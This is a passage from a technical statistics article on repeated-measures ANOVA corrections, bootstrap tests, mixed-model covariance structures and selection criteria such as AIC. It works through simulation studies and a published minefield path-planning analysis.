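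Haverkamp and Beauducel (2018), in *Differences of Type I error rates for ANOVA and Multilevel-Linear-Models*, then compared SPSS with SAS, another statistics package, using smaller samples. Their 144 cells crossed nine combinations of method and software with 9 or 12 conditions, samples of 15, 20, 25 or 30, and sphericity holding or failing. The Huynh-Feldt correction again kept the false-positive rate near 5% in both packages. The unstructured model did not, as these rates for 12 conditions with sphericity holding show. The rates for samples of 100 come from an additional simulation.

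| Unstructured mixed model | n = 15 | n = 30 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSS | 69.4% | 24.7% | 8.8% |
| SAS | 56.3% | 19.6% | 7.8% |
| SAS with Kenward-Roger | 36.9% | 9.9% | 5.7% |

The SPSS figures arise because, with complete data, the F from an unstructured model is T²/(k − 1), without the factor (n − k + 1)/(n − 1) that makes Hotelling's test exact. In an example from the 2017 paper, with 90 men and nine questionnaire items, SPSS used 89 denominator degrees of freedom, while the exact test has 82. With this F and n − 1 denominator degrees of freedom, the calculated false-positive rate is 23% for nine conditions and 20 subjects, and 69% for 12 conditions and 15 subjects, almost exactly as in the simulations. Hotelling's test would have had a rate of 5% on the same data. The multivariate approach therefore need not be ruled out when there are few environments, but the exact test should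 be used.

Haverkamp and Beauducel couldn't explain why SAS and SPSS disagreed, and switching SAS to SPSS's method for degrees of freedom made no difference. When sphericity failed, the compound-symmetry model also gave different results in the two packages, with too many false positives in SPSS and too few in SAS. Experimenters who use a mixed model should therefore report the software and the method for degrees of freedom.

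The 2023 simulations behind the 15.86% figure covered 437 combinations of ε, sample size and number of conditions, all with normal data. Both corrections kept the false-positive rate between 2.5% and 7.5% in every combination. Judged by a stricter range of 4.5% to 5.5%, Greenhouse-Geisser did better when ε was below 0.60 and Huynh-Feldt did better when it was 0.60 or higher. Other authors had put the dividing line at 0.75, based on Huynh and Feldt's results.

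### Skewed data

Long-tailed outcomes are harder to correct for, because the derivation of ε assumes normal data. In *How to proceed when both normality and sphericity are violated*, Blanca, Alarcón and colleagues (2024) simulated 4,807 combinations with 3, 4 or 6 conditions, 10 to 300 subjects, and eleven non-normal distributions. With mild or moderate skew, both corrections kept the false-positive rate between 2.5% and 7.5% whenever ε was 0.60 or lower, even with 10 subjects.

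The corrections failed when extreme skew, a low ε and a small sample occurred together. The table gives the average false-positive rate, with the highest in brackets, for values of ε up to 0.60 and the two most skewed distributions. One of these distributions is the exponential, in which most values are small and a few are very large.

| Subjects | Ordinary F | Greenhouse-Geisser | Huynh-Feldt |
|---|---|---|---|
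| 10 | 13.4% (19.8%) | 8.2% (11.8%) | 9.2% (12.3%) |
| 30 | 11.2% (16.3%) | 6.6% (7.9%) | 6.9% (8.0%) |
| 100 | 10.1% (14.2%) | 5.6% (6.3%) | 5.7% (6.4%) |
| 300 | 9.7% (13.8%) | 5.2% (5.8%) | 5.2% (5.8%) |

With more subjects, the false positive rate of the corrected tests returns to 5%, but that of the ordinary F test stays near 10%. Skew causes problems mainly in small samples, whereas a failure of sphericity affects the ordinary F test at any sample size. For a simulation experiment with occasional very long paths, 40 or more environments should be enough for either correction. The 2026 guidance by Blanca and colleagues is more cautious about the within factor and its interactions when groups of environments are equal in size. It recommends the corrected tests with more than 20 subjects in total when ε̂ is about 0.60, and more than 60 when it is about 0.50.

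If more environments are out of the question, a bootstrap can replace the F table. Blanca, Bono and colleagues (2025), in *Cuándo Usar F-Bootstrap en ANOVA Unifactorial de Medidas Repetidas*, tested the following version:

1. Calculate F from the original data.
2. Subtract each condition's mean from its scores, so that the null hypothesis is true in the adjusted data.
3. Draw n whole rows at random, with replacement. A row holds all the scores from one environment, so the correlations between conditions survive.
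4. Calculate F for the new data set, and repeat the drawing 599 times in all.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the original F is at least as large as the 569th of the 599 values in ascending order.

With three or four conditions, the bootstrap controlled the false positive rate under all but the most extreme skew, even with 10 subjects. It gave too many false positives in a few settings with 10 to 20 subjects, extreme skew and a low ε. In those settings, testing at the 2.5% level lowered the rate to about 5% or 6%. With six conditions and a high ε, the bootstrap was sometimes too strict. It is therefore most useful where the other corrections are weakest, and it has no advantage when the data are close to spherical.

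The evidence on the multivariate test with small, skewed samples is mixed. One earlier simulation reviewed by Blanca and colleagues in 2024 found the test reliable with 25 subjects, four or six conditions and an ε of 0.50. Another found that it gave too many false positives with fewer than 30 subjects when both assumptions failed badly, and that it did worse than the corrected F tests.

### A rule for practice

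With three or more conditions, the best default is to correct the degrees of freedom every time, without first running Mauchly's test, which can miss serious violations when there are few environments. The correction reduces power only slightly when sphericity holds. In the 2023 simulations with an ε of 1, the false-positive rate was between 4.5% and 5.5% in 93% of settings for the ordinary F test and in 89.5% for the Huynh-Feldt correction. With hundreds of environments and data close to spherical, either estimate of ε is close to 1 and the correction has almost no effect.

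Blanca and colleagues recommend reporting the Greenhouse-Geisser result if the two corrections agree. If the corrections disagree, they recommend Greenhouse-Geisser when ε̂ is below 0.60 and Huynh-Feldt otherwise. This gives the same decision as always using Huynh-Feldt when ε̂ is at least 0.60 and Greenhouse-Geisser when it is lower. Their simulations set the true ε, but an experimenter has only the estimate. With five conditions and ten subjects, a true ε of 0.75 gives an average estimate of 0.60, so an experimenter following the rule will often use the stricter correction unnecessarily. The test then loses some power but doesn't produce more false positives. The experimenter should choose a rule before seeing the p-values.

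For simulation experiments, this leads to the following procedure:

- **By default**, run at least 40 environments and report F with corrected degrees of freedom, along with ε̂.
- **If some pairs of agents are much more alike than others** and there are several dozen more environments than conditions, plan on Hotelling's test, which can detect small differences between similar agents.
- **If some runs are missing**, use a mixed model with the Kenward-Roger correction. With an unstructured matrix and about a dozen conditions, plan on 100 environments.
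- **If the sample has to stay below about 30** and the outcome is very skewed, use the bootstrap, at the 2.5% level if there are 20 environments or fewer.

An experiment also needs more environments when ε is low. In the 2024 simulations with six conditions and a medium-sized effect, the corrected tests needed about 40 subjects to reach 80% power when ε was 0.90, 80 or 90 when it was 0.30, and about 120 when it was 0.20. A low estimate of ε from a pilot is therefore a reason to plan a larger experiment or to choose the multivariate test in advance.

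## What does each covariance structure assume?

A covariance structure specifies the whole covariance matrix of the conditions with a limited number of parameters. More flexible structures are less likely to be wrong, but estimating them takes more environments. When every condition has run in every environment, the choice of structure affects the standard errors of the estimated differences between conditions, and therefore the p-values, but not the estimates themselves.

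### Six structures for four conditions

The matrices below follow the SAS manual *The MIXED Procedure*, which documents a widely used mixed-model program. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one condition, and the entry in row i and column j is the covariance between conditions i and j.

The independence structure assumes one common variance and zero covariances. It describes runs that each have their own environment, or runs whose shared seed no longer has an effect because their random draws are misaligned.

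| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | σ² | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | σ² | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | σ² |

Compound symmetry (CS) assumes that every agent has the same variance and every pair of agents has the same correlation. It describes four equally variable planners run on the same maps, where a hard map lengthens every planner's path by the same amount and no two planners are more alike than any other two.

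| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | ρσ² | ρσ² | ρσ² |
| 2 | ρσ² | σ² | ρσ² | ρσ² |
| 3 | ρσ² | ρσ² | σ² | ρσ² |
| 4 | ρσ² | ρσ² | ρσ² | σ² |

Heterogeneous compound symmetry (CSH) assumes the same correlation between every pair of conditions but gives each condition its own standard deviation. It would suit a comparison of one cautious planner, whose path lengths are steady, with three riskier planners whose path lengths vary more.

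| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ₁² | ρσ₁σ₂ | ρσ₁σ₃ | ρσ₁σ₄ |
| 2 | ρσ₁σ₂ | σ₂² | ρσ₂σ₃ | ρσ₂σ₄ |
| 3 | ρσ₁σ₃ | ρσ₂σ₃ | σ₃² | ρσ₃σ₄ |
| 4 | ρσ₁σ₄ | ρσ₂σ₄ | ρσ₃σ₄ | σ₄² |

The first-order autoregressive structure, AR(1), assumes that the correlation between results in two conditions falls as the distance between the conditions grows. It could describe one agent crossing the same map with 20, 30, 40 and 50 obstacles, if results are more similar for neighbouring obstacle counts than for distant ones.

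| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | ρσ² | ρ²σ² | ρ³σ² |
| 2 | ρσ² | σ² | ρσ² | ρ²σ² |
| 3 | ρ²σ² | ρσ² | σ² | ρσ² |
| 4 | ρ³σ² | ρ²σ² | ρσ² | σ² |

The heterogeneous version, ARH(1), would fit the same experiment if path lengths also became more variable as obstacles were added.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ₁² | ρσ₁σ₂ | ρ²σ₁σ₃ | ρ³σ₁σ₄ |
| 2 | ρσ₁σ₂ | σ₂² | ρσ₂σ₃ | ρ²σ₂σ₄ |
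| 3 | ρ²σ₁σ₃ | ρσ₂σ₃ | σ₃² | ρσ₃σ₄ |
| 4 | ρ³σ₁σ₄ | ρ²σ₂σ₄ | ρσ₃σ₄ | σ₄² |

The unstructured matrix (UN) assumes no pattern, so it can describe any set of agents, such as two versions of one planner alongside two unrelated planners.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ₁² | σ₁₂ | σ₁₃ | σ₁₄ |
| 2 | σ₁₂ | σ₂² | σ₂₃ | σ₂₄ |
| 3 | σ₁₃ | σ₂₃ | σ₃² | σ₃₄ |
| 4 | σ₁₄ | σ₂₄ | σ₃₄ | σ₄² |

### A random environment effect produces compound symmetry

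The model behind repeated-measures ANOVA adds a random environment effect m and an independent residual e to each condition's mean. Two scores from the same map share m but have different residuals, so

variance of a score = var(m) + var(e)

covariance of two scores from one map = var(m)

Neither expression depends on which conditions we pick, so the structure is compound symmetry with ρ = var(m) / [var(m) + var(e)]. In the running table, the estimate of var(e) is the residual mean square, 2.0. The mean square for maps estimates var(e) + 3 var(m), because each map mean averages three agents. The estimate of var(m) is therefore (2,081.3 − 2.0)/3 = 693.1, which gives ρ = 0.997.

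A random environment effect can't represent a negative correlation. Littell, Pendergast and Natarajan (2000), in *Modelling covariance structure in the analysis of repeated measures data*, describe another way to specify compound symmetry, which omits the random effect and gives the residuals a common covariance. The two versions give identical results when the correlation is positive, but the second also allows negative correlations, down to −1/(k − 1) for k conditions. The second is safer when agents might do badly on opposite kinds of map.

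Random effects can produce other patterns too. If each map has its own baseline and its own slope (the rate at which paths lengthen as obstacles are added), the variances and correlations change with the number of obstacles.

### Counting parameters

| Structure | Parameters for k conditions | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CS | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AR(1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
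| CSH | k + 1 | 5 | 6 | 96 |
| ARH(1) | k + 1 | 5 | 6 | 96 |
| UN | k(k + 1)/2 | 10 | 15 | 4,560 |

Fitting an unstructured matrix to the data for one clutter type in the 2012 minefield study would mean estimating 4,560 parameters from 9,500 path lengths on 100 maps.

Each entry of that matrix would still be usable on its own. With complete data, the unstructured estimate is the ordinary sample covariance matrix, so the standard error of the difference between any two conditions is the same as in a paired t-test on 100 maps. But a test that uses all the entries together has to invert the matrix, which magnifies their errors. If the data were normal and all 95 conditions had the same true mean, the F from an unstructured model would average about 25 instead of about 1.

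A structure that reflects the design needs far fewer parameters. SAS offers "direct product" structures, which multiply one matrix for the first factor by another for the second. Combining an unstructured matrix for the 19 windows with an AR(1) matrix for the five obstacle numbers takes only 190 + 1 = 191 parameters. This structure assumes that the correlation falls with obstacle number in the same way in every window.

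Aksakallı and Ceyhan considered UN, CS, AR(1) and ARH(1), or variants of them. They mention that the variances could differ between all 95 combinations, or only between windows or window shapes.

### AR(1) needs ordered, evenly spaced conditions

In AR(1), the correlation between two conditions is ρ raised to the number of steps between them, so the conditions must have an order. Obstacle numbers of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 are ordered, and so are the eight straight strips in the 2012 study, which lie 10 units apart. Aksakallı and Ceyhan expected correlations among windows of the same shape to depend on their distance from the target.

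AR(1) assumes that the measurements have a meaningful order, which a list of agents lacks. With ρ = 0.6 and the order A, B, C, AR(1) gives A and C a correlation of 0.36. If we list B first, the correlation between A and C rises to 0.6 and that between B and C drops to 0.36, even though the data are the same. SAS builds the matrix in the order of the rows in the data file, so sorting the agents by name could change the p-values. Reordering has no such effect under CS, CSH or UN.

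AR(1) is also unsuitable for the full list of 95 combinations, even though both factors have numeric levels. If we sort the list by window, the run with 60 obstacles in one window comes right before the run with 20 obstacles in the next, and AR(1) treats them as close neighbours.

Spacing matters because AR(1) treats every step between adjacent levels as equal. With 20, 30 and 60 obstacles, it would give 30 and 60 the same correlation as 20 and 30. SAS's spatial power structure uses the actual distance instead. If the correlation is 0.6 for runs ten obstacles apart, it is 0.6³ = 0.22 for runs thirty apart. JMP, another statistics program, also requires a numeric variable for AR(1), such as days since the start of a trial (*Repeated Measures Example*, 2021).

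Equally spaced obstacle counts don't guarantee that the results change at a steady rate. Going from 20 to 30 obstacles increases the count by 50%, while going from 50 to 60 increases it by only 20%. The agent's behaviour may also change abruptly when the field becomes dense enough that the agent goes around the edge.

Another weakness of AR(1) for paired runs is that its correlations shrink towards zero as the obstacle counts get further apart. Even the runs with 20 and 60 obstacles share a clutter map, which can keep them correlated. Adding a random environment effect to AR(1) fixes this, because the correlation then falls towards a level above zero. Iowa State University's *Stat 471/571* course notes call this combination unpopular but say that it often fits better than any other model.

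Littell and colleagues give an example from a drug trial with 72 patients, whose lung function was measured hourly for eight hours. The estimated correlation between the first and last hours was 0.64 with an unstructured covariance, 0.34 with AR(1), and 0.69 with AR(1) plus a random patient effect.

### Fitting the model

If we knew the covariance matrix V of all the scores, generalised least squares would give the most precise unbiased estimates of the condition means:

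b = (X′V⁻¹X)⁻¹X′V⁻¹y

covariance matrix of b = (X′V⁻¹X)⁻¹

Here y is the column of scores and X is a table of zeros and ones that assigns each score to its condition. V has one block per environment, which contains the chosen covariance structure, and zeros elsewhere because environments are independent. Multiplying by V⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy scores and accounts for the information correlated scores share.

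In practice, the software estimates V from the data and uses the estimate in both formulas. An experimenter can specify the pattern of V directly, which is usually called generalised least squares, or build it from random effects and residuals, which gives a mixed model. The names overlap, because the "mixed model for repeated measures" of clinical trials usually has no random effects, as Jackson, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Should the pharmaceutical industry consider using high-order autoregressive models*.

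**Maximum likelihood (ML)** estimates are the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. ML variance estimates are too small on average because they are calculated as if the estimated condition means were the true ones. **Restricted maximum likelihood (REML)** avoids this by using only the part of the data that doesn't depend on the condition means.

In the running table, agent A's squared distances from its mean add up to 2,000. With an unstructured matrix, ML divides this sum by the four maps and gets a variance of 500, while REML divides it by the three degrees of freedom and gets 667. Under compound symmetry, REML estimates the residual variance as 2.0, which matches the ANOVA estimate, and ML estimates it as 1.5. The standard error of a difference between two agents is then 1.00 with REML and 0.87 with ML.

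With 100 maps, the two standard errors differ by only about 0.5%. REML is the better choice for reporting results, and it is the default in SAS. However, REML likelihoods are comparable only between models with the same fixed effects, which matters when choosing a structure by AIC or a likelihood-ratio test.

### What a wrong structure does to standard errors

With complete data and a separate mean for each condition, generalised least squares gives the ordinary condition means whatever V is, because every map has a full row of scores with the same covariance matrix and so gets equal weight. But the standard error of a difference depends on both conditions' variances and their covariance, all of which are determined by the chosen structure.

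Suppose the path lengths for 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 obstacles really follow AR(1), with a variance of 100 and ρ = 0.6. The difference between conditions d steps apart has variance 2 × 100 × (1 − 0.6ᵈ), which is 80 for neighbours and 174 for the two ends. An experimenter who fits compound symmetry gets one value for all ten pairs. It is their average, (4 × 80 + 3 × 128 + 2 × 156.8 + 174.1)/10 = 119.2. With 100 maps, the standard errors are:

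| Steps apart | True variance of the difference | True standard error | Standard error under CS | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 128 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 156.8 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 8.7% |
| 4 | 174.1 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 10.5% |

Assuming compound symmetry makes the standard error 17% too small for the comparison of 20 with 60 obstacles, which therefore gives twice as many false positives as it should. For neighbouring obstacle counts, the standard error is 22% too large, which reduces power. A true difference of 2.5 units between neighbouring counts would be significant 66% of the time, compared with 80% if the standard error were correct.

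The overall F test would show little of this because the departure from sphericity is only moderate (ε = 0.75). Compound symmetry also gives the right standard error for a map's average over all five conditions, so assuming it doesn't distort comparisons of clutter types on that average.

The trial of Littell and colleagues shows the same pattern in real data. These are the standard errors for the change in lung function among the 24 patients on one drug:

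| Structure | Hour 1 to 2 | Hour 1 to 5 | Hour 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| CS | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| AR(1) | 0.056 | 0.101 | 0.121 |
| AR(1) with random patient effect | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| UN | 0.047 | 0.082 | 0.089 |

The estimated changes between hours were identical under every structure. Compared with the unstructured covariance (UN), compound symmetry (CS) gave standard errors that were too large for changes between adjacent hours and too small for changes between distant hours. AR(1) gave standard errors that were too large for distant hours, because it underestimates their correlation. The F statistic for hour was 38.9 under CS, 7.4 under AR(1) and 13.7 under UN.

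Assuming independence when scores are positively correlated overstates the standard errors of comparisons within an environment and understates those of comparisons between groups of environments. Iowa State's notes give an example with asparagus plots, each harvested at one of four intensities and measured in three years. The standard error for the difference between two years was 10.5 under independence and between 6.2 and 7.8 under the other structures. For the difference between two harvesting intensities, it was 12.1 under independence and about 18 under the others.

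A wrong covariance structure can make standard errors too large or too small depending on the comparison, so simulations disagree about which error is more common. Both errors occur in the same model in the obstacle example. *Score-based Tests for Explaining Upper-Level Heterogeneity in Linear Mixed Models* (2019) cites work by Kwok and colleagues in which wrong structures made standard errors too large, which reduces power. Ren, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Subgroup Heterogeneity in Carryover Effects*, found the opposite. They simulated three measurements per person, with variances of 9, 22 and 28 and unequal correlations, and tested whether the after-effect of an earlier treatment differed between two subgroups. Compound symmetry gave 11.3% to 12.7% false positives, independence 6.6% to 8.6%, and UN 4.4% to 6.5%. The estimates had almost no bias.

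Choosing too simple a structure is usually a more dangerous mistake than choosing one that is too complex. In simulations by Ren and colleagues, UN kept the false-positive rate close to 5% and had similar power even when compound symmetry was true. Swinton (2024), in *The effects of variance-covariance misspecification in randomised controlled trials*, simulated trials of two exercise programmes in which participants differed in both initial strength and rate of improvement. When the programmes were equally good, a model with only a random baseline per person gave false positives in roughly 7% to 40% of trials. Measuring each person more often raised this rate, because the model treated the extra measurements as new evidence about the programme. Models that were more complex than necessary kept the rate close to 5%.

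An experimenter would make the same mistake by testing whether paths lengthen faster in regular clutter than in clustered clutter without accounting for differences in slope between maps. But Haverkamp and Beauducel's simulations showed that flexible structures lose their advantage when there are few environments. Ren and colleagues had only three measurements per person and used the Kenward-Roger correction.

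### Missing runs

When runs are missing, a wrong covariance structure can bias the estimates as well as the standard errors, because the model then uses the correlations to infer the missing scores.

Jackson and colleagues simulated 200 patients over 10 visits, with a true treatment effect of 1 at every visit. Patients with low initial scores dropped out first, more of them from the control group. The unstructured model failed to fit in all 1,000 data sets. AR(1) always fitted, but its correlations fell too fast, and it underestimated the effect by about 0.1 to 0.25 from the third visit on. A fifth-order autoregressive model, in which each score depends on the previous five, removed most of this bias.

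A simulation has the same problem if the experimenter discards runs that stop at a time limit. Slow maps then lose more runs than fast ones, especially with many obstacles. Unlike a patient who has left a trial, an unfinished run can usually be repeated with a longer limit. This restores complete data, so the estimates again don't depend on the covariance structure.

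## How do AIC and likelihood-ratio tests choose a covariance structure?

Both methods compare how probable the data are under each fitted structure. A likelihood-ratio test compares two structures, one a special case of the other, and checks whether the more general one fits better by more than chance would explain. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, adds a penalty for every parameter and can rank any set of structures. Neither method reliably identifies the true structure in small experiments. For the 2012 minefield study, they give strong evidence that path lengths varied more under some obstacle layouts than others, but little evidence about the pattern of correlations.

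### The two formulas

Let log L be the logarithm of the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, and p the number of parameters. Then

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

LR = 2 × (log L of the larger structure − log L of the smaller)

The structure with the smallest AIC is preferred. The likelihood-ratio test compares LR with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters in the larger structure. With REML, both formulas apply only when all models have the same fixed effects.

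AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter because an unnecessary parameter lowers −2 log L by about 1 on average, by fitting some of the noise in the data, and would raise it by about 1 if we applied the fitted model to new environments. AIC therefore estimates how well each structure would predict new data, apart from a constant that is the same for all structures.

When one structure contains the other, AIC favours the larger one if LR is more than twice the number of extra parameters. This amounts to a likelihood-ratio test with a varying significance level:

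| Extra parameters | AIC favours the larger structure if LR exceeds | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15.7% |
| 3 | 6 | 11.2% |
| 8 | 16 | 4.2% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.5% |

AIC is more lenient than a 5% test for up to seven extra parameters and stricter from eight on.

The running table, with four maps and three agents, is small enough to work through by hand. With complete data, the REML −2 log L depends only on the mean squares and the sample covariance matrix. Without the constants that all structures share, −2 log L is 9 ln 695.1 = 58.9 for independence and 3 ln 2,081.3 + 6 ln 2.0 = 27.1 for compound symmetry. For the unstructured matrix, it is three times the log determinant of the sample covariance matrix, or 3 ln 1,481.5 = 21.9.

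| Structure | Covariance parameters | −2 log L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| CS | 2 | 27.1 | 31.1 |
| Huynh and Feldt's spherical pattern | 4 | 23.9 | 31.9 |
| UN | 6 | 21.9 | 33.9 |

AIC is lowest for compound symmetry. The likelihood-ratio test does not reject compound symmetry, because an unstructured covariance matrix reduces −2 log-likelihood by only 5.2 with four extra parameters (p = 0.27). With four maps, however, the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation, and neither method could detect a moderate departure from compound symmetry.

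### Which structures contain which

One structure contains another if fixing some of its parameters produces the smaller one. The structures from the previous section form three chains:

- independence, CS, CSH, UN
- independence, AR(1), ARH(1), UN
- independence, CS, Huynh and Feldt's spherical pattern, UN

AR(1) is ARH(1) with all the standard deviations equal, so a likelihood-ratio test between the two has k − 1 degrees of freedom for k conditions. A test of CS against UN has k(k + 1)/2 − 2 degrees of freedom.

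With three or more conditions, CS is not a special case of ARH(1). CS gives every pair of conditions the same correlation, while ARH(1) gives adjacent conditions a correlation of ρ, conditions two steps apart ρ², and conditions three steps apart ρ³. The two structures can agree only if the correlation is 0 or 1.

The chi-square distribution for LR assumes that if the smaller structure is true, the larger one is too, so any improvement in fit comes from fitting noise. If CS is true with a correlation of 0.5, ARH(1) is false and may fit worse than CS despite its additional parameters. LR would then be negative, which a chi-square variable can't be. AIC can still compare the two because it doesn't require one model to contain the other.

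### Six comparisons in the minefields

Aksakallı and Ceyhan used AIC and likelihood-ratio tests to compare the most effective obstacle layouts. For each clutter type, they considered four forms (the whole field, straight strips, V-shapes and W-shapes) and took the combination of window and obstacle number with the longest mean path in each. They kept all combinations that were practically tied within a form, which gave four to seven conditions. They fitted four covariance structures, each with one mean per form, and ran Mauchly's test.

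The table gives the AIC values, with the lowest in each row in bold:

| Clutter | Conditions | CS | AR(1) | ARH(1) | UN | Mauchly's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7 | 7,490.54 | 7,487.76 | **7,394.55** | 7,421.18 | < 0.0001 |
| Inhomogeneous Poisson | 4 | 4,048.91 | 4,053.76 | **4,025.68** | 4,028.11 | 0.2172 |
| Matérn | 4 | 4,159.92 | 4,158.47 | **4,154.23** | 4,162.26 | 0.1032 |
| Thomas | 4 | 4,197.73 | 4,197.64 | **4,161.16** | 4,164.06 | 0.0005 |
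| Hardcore | 5 | 5,244.09 | 5,246.43 | 5,228.94 | **5,225.46** | 0.0764 |
| Strauss | 6 | 6,399.31 | 6,398.92 | **6,339.26** | 6,353.29 | 0.0002 |

Inhomogeneous Poisson clutter gets denser towards the target. Matérn and Thomas are the two clustered types, and hardcore and Strauss the two regular ones.

Aksakallı and Ceyhan write that CS had the smallest AIC for inhomogeneous Poisson clutter and that ARH(1) had the smallest for the other five types. Their AIC values contradict this for two clutter types. For inhomogeneous Poisson clutter, the AIC of CS is 23 points higher than that of ARH(1) and 21 points higher than that of UN. For hardcore clutter, the AIC of UN is 3.5 points lower than that of ARH(1).

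The published table also contains two numerical errors. It lists 14 parameters for UN with hardcore clutter, but the printed AIC and log likelihood imply 18, since 2 × 2,594.73 + 2 × 18 = 5,225.46. The reported p-value of 0.0107 against ARH(1) also implies 18, because it corresponds to an LR of 21.47 on nine degrees of freedom. For Thomas clutter, the printed AIC of UN is 4,167.06, but the log likelihood and 14 parameters give 4,164.06, the value used above. Neither error changes which structure has the lowest AIC.

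Random clutter has seven conditions, so a fully unstructured matrix would need 28 covariance parameters, which with four means makes 32. The table lists 29, which matches 21 correlations, four variances and four means. The fitted variances therefore differed between the four forms but not between layouts of the same form.

### Unequal variances explain most of the result

ARH(1) differs from CS by letting the variances differ and making the correlations fall with distance. Comparing AR(1) with the other structures separates these two effects. AR(1) and CS have the same number of parameters, so the difference between their AICs depends only on how well their correlation patterns fit. AR(1) has the lower AIC for four clutter types and CS for two, and the gap never exceeds 4.9 points.

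Allowing unequal variances makes a much larger difference. The first test below compares AR(1) with ARH(1), and the second compares CS with UN. Both are valid chi-square tests because the smaller structure in each is a special case of the larger one.

| Clutter | AR(1) against ARH(1), 3 degrees of freedom | CS against UN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.2 (p < 0.0001) | 115.4 on 23 (p < 0.0001) |
| Inhomogeneous Poisson | 34.1 (p < 0.0001) | 36.8 on 8 (p < 0.0001) |
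| Matérn | 10.2 (p = 0.017) | 13.7 on 8 (p = 0.09) |
| Thomas | 42.5 (p < 0.0001) | 49.7 on 8 (p < 0.0001) |
| Hardcore | 23.5 (p < 0.0001) | 42.6 on 12 (p < 0.0001) |
| Strauss | 65.7 (p < 0.0001) | 80.0 on 17 (p < 0.0001) |

The Matérn row shows the advantage of a specific test. The first test, which is only for unequal variances, is significant. The second also allows any pattern of correlations, which adds five degrees of freedom, and it falls just short of significance.

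Aksakallı and Ceyhan also give p-values for CS against ARH(1), calculated from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. These p-values are not valid because CS is not a special case of ARH(1). For five clutter types, the valid test against UN also rejects CS, so the conclusion that CS fits badly still holds. For Matérn clutter, the reported p = 0.0086 overstates the evidence against CS.

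Heterogeneous compound symmetry (CSH), which was not among the candidates, would have provided a better test for unequal variances. ARH(1) is unsuitable here because the four forms have no natural order. CSH has as many parameters as ARH(1) and includes CS as a special case, so it could have been compared with ARH(1) by AIC and with CS by a likelihood-ratio test with three degrees of freedom. For inhomogeneous Poisson clutter, CSH might well have had a lower AIC than ARH(1). If unequal variances had lowered the AIC of CS by as much as they lowered that of AR(1), the AIC of CSH would be about 4,021, compared with 4,025.68 for ARH(1).

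### How Mauchly's test can miss a failure of compound symmetry

For inhomogeneous Poisson clutter, Mauchly's test is not significant (p = 0.2172), but the likelihood-ratio test firmly rejects CS in favour of UN. The results are compatible because sphericity allows unequal variances as long as the covariances compensate for them.

We can split the test of CS against UN into two parts by placing Huynh and Feldt's spherical pattern between them. In the running table, −2 log L falls by 3.2 from CS to the spherical pattern and by another 2.0 from there to UN. Assuming sphericity holds, the first part tests whether the variances are equal, which Mauchly's test does not check. The second part is Mauchly's test without its small-sample correction.

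With four conditions, CS imposes eight constraints on the covariance matrix, and five of them are the constraints of sphericity. A Mauchly p-value of 0.2172 corresponds to a chi-square of about 7 on five degrees of freedom. If both tests used the same data, about 30 of the 36.8 is left for the other three constraints, which require equal variances. The spherical pattern would then have an AIC of about 4,025, almost the same as that of ARH(1).

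The non-significant result supports only the use of the ordinary F test to compare the four forms, and that test doesn't need equal variances. Aksakallı and Ceyhan took the result as support for compound symmetry (CS), which does need them.

### How often do the criteria find the true structure?

Several other criteria use the same formula as AIC with a different penalty. The table gives the penalty per parameter, where n is the number of environments (some programs count runs instead):

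| Criterion | Penalty | n = 12 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Hannan-Quinn (HQIC) | 2 ln(ln n) | 1.82 | 3.05 | 3.87 |
| Bayesian (BIC) | ln n | 2.48 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Consistent AIC (CAIC) | ln n + 1 | 3.48 | 5.61 | 7.91 |

A larger penalty leads to simpler structures. In the minefield study, using BIC would change the choice from UN to ARH(1) for hardcore clutter and from ARH(1) to AR(1) for Matérn clutter.

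*A Simulation Study to Evaluate PROC MIXED Analysis of Repeated Measures Data* (Guerin and Stroup, 2000) tested all four criteria on simulated experiments with two treatments, six subjects per treatment and six measurements per subject. The study generated 500 data sets for each of 13 scenarios and fitted eight structures to each data set. When the data followed AR(1) plus a random subject effect, how often the criteria selected the true structure depended on the autocorrelation ρ. With ρ = 0.75, AIC selected it about 65% of the time, BIC about 80% and CAIC about 90%. With ρ = 0.25, all four criteria selected CS more often than the true structure, and AIC was right only about 30% of the time. CAIC did well when the true structure was simple, but it also tended to select simple structures when the true one was complex.

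Keselman and colleagues (1998) also found low success rates in a study with three groups of subjects, eleven candidate structures and 26 conditions, which Yanosky (2007) reviews in *Comparability of Covariance Structures and Accuracy of Information Criteria in Mixed Model*. AIC selected the true structure 47% of the time and BIC 35%, and in 14 conditions BIC never selected it. Guerin and Stroup point out that the software of the time calculated BIC incorrectly, so the 35% may not apply to current programs.

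These percentages depend heavily on the list of candidates. In a 2002 study by Ferron and colleagues, also reviewed by Yanosky, the only candidates were independence and AR(1), the true structure. AIC selected AR(1) 79% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 3% to 100%, depending mostly on the number of measurements per subject.

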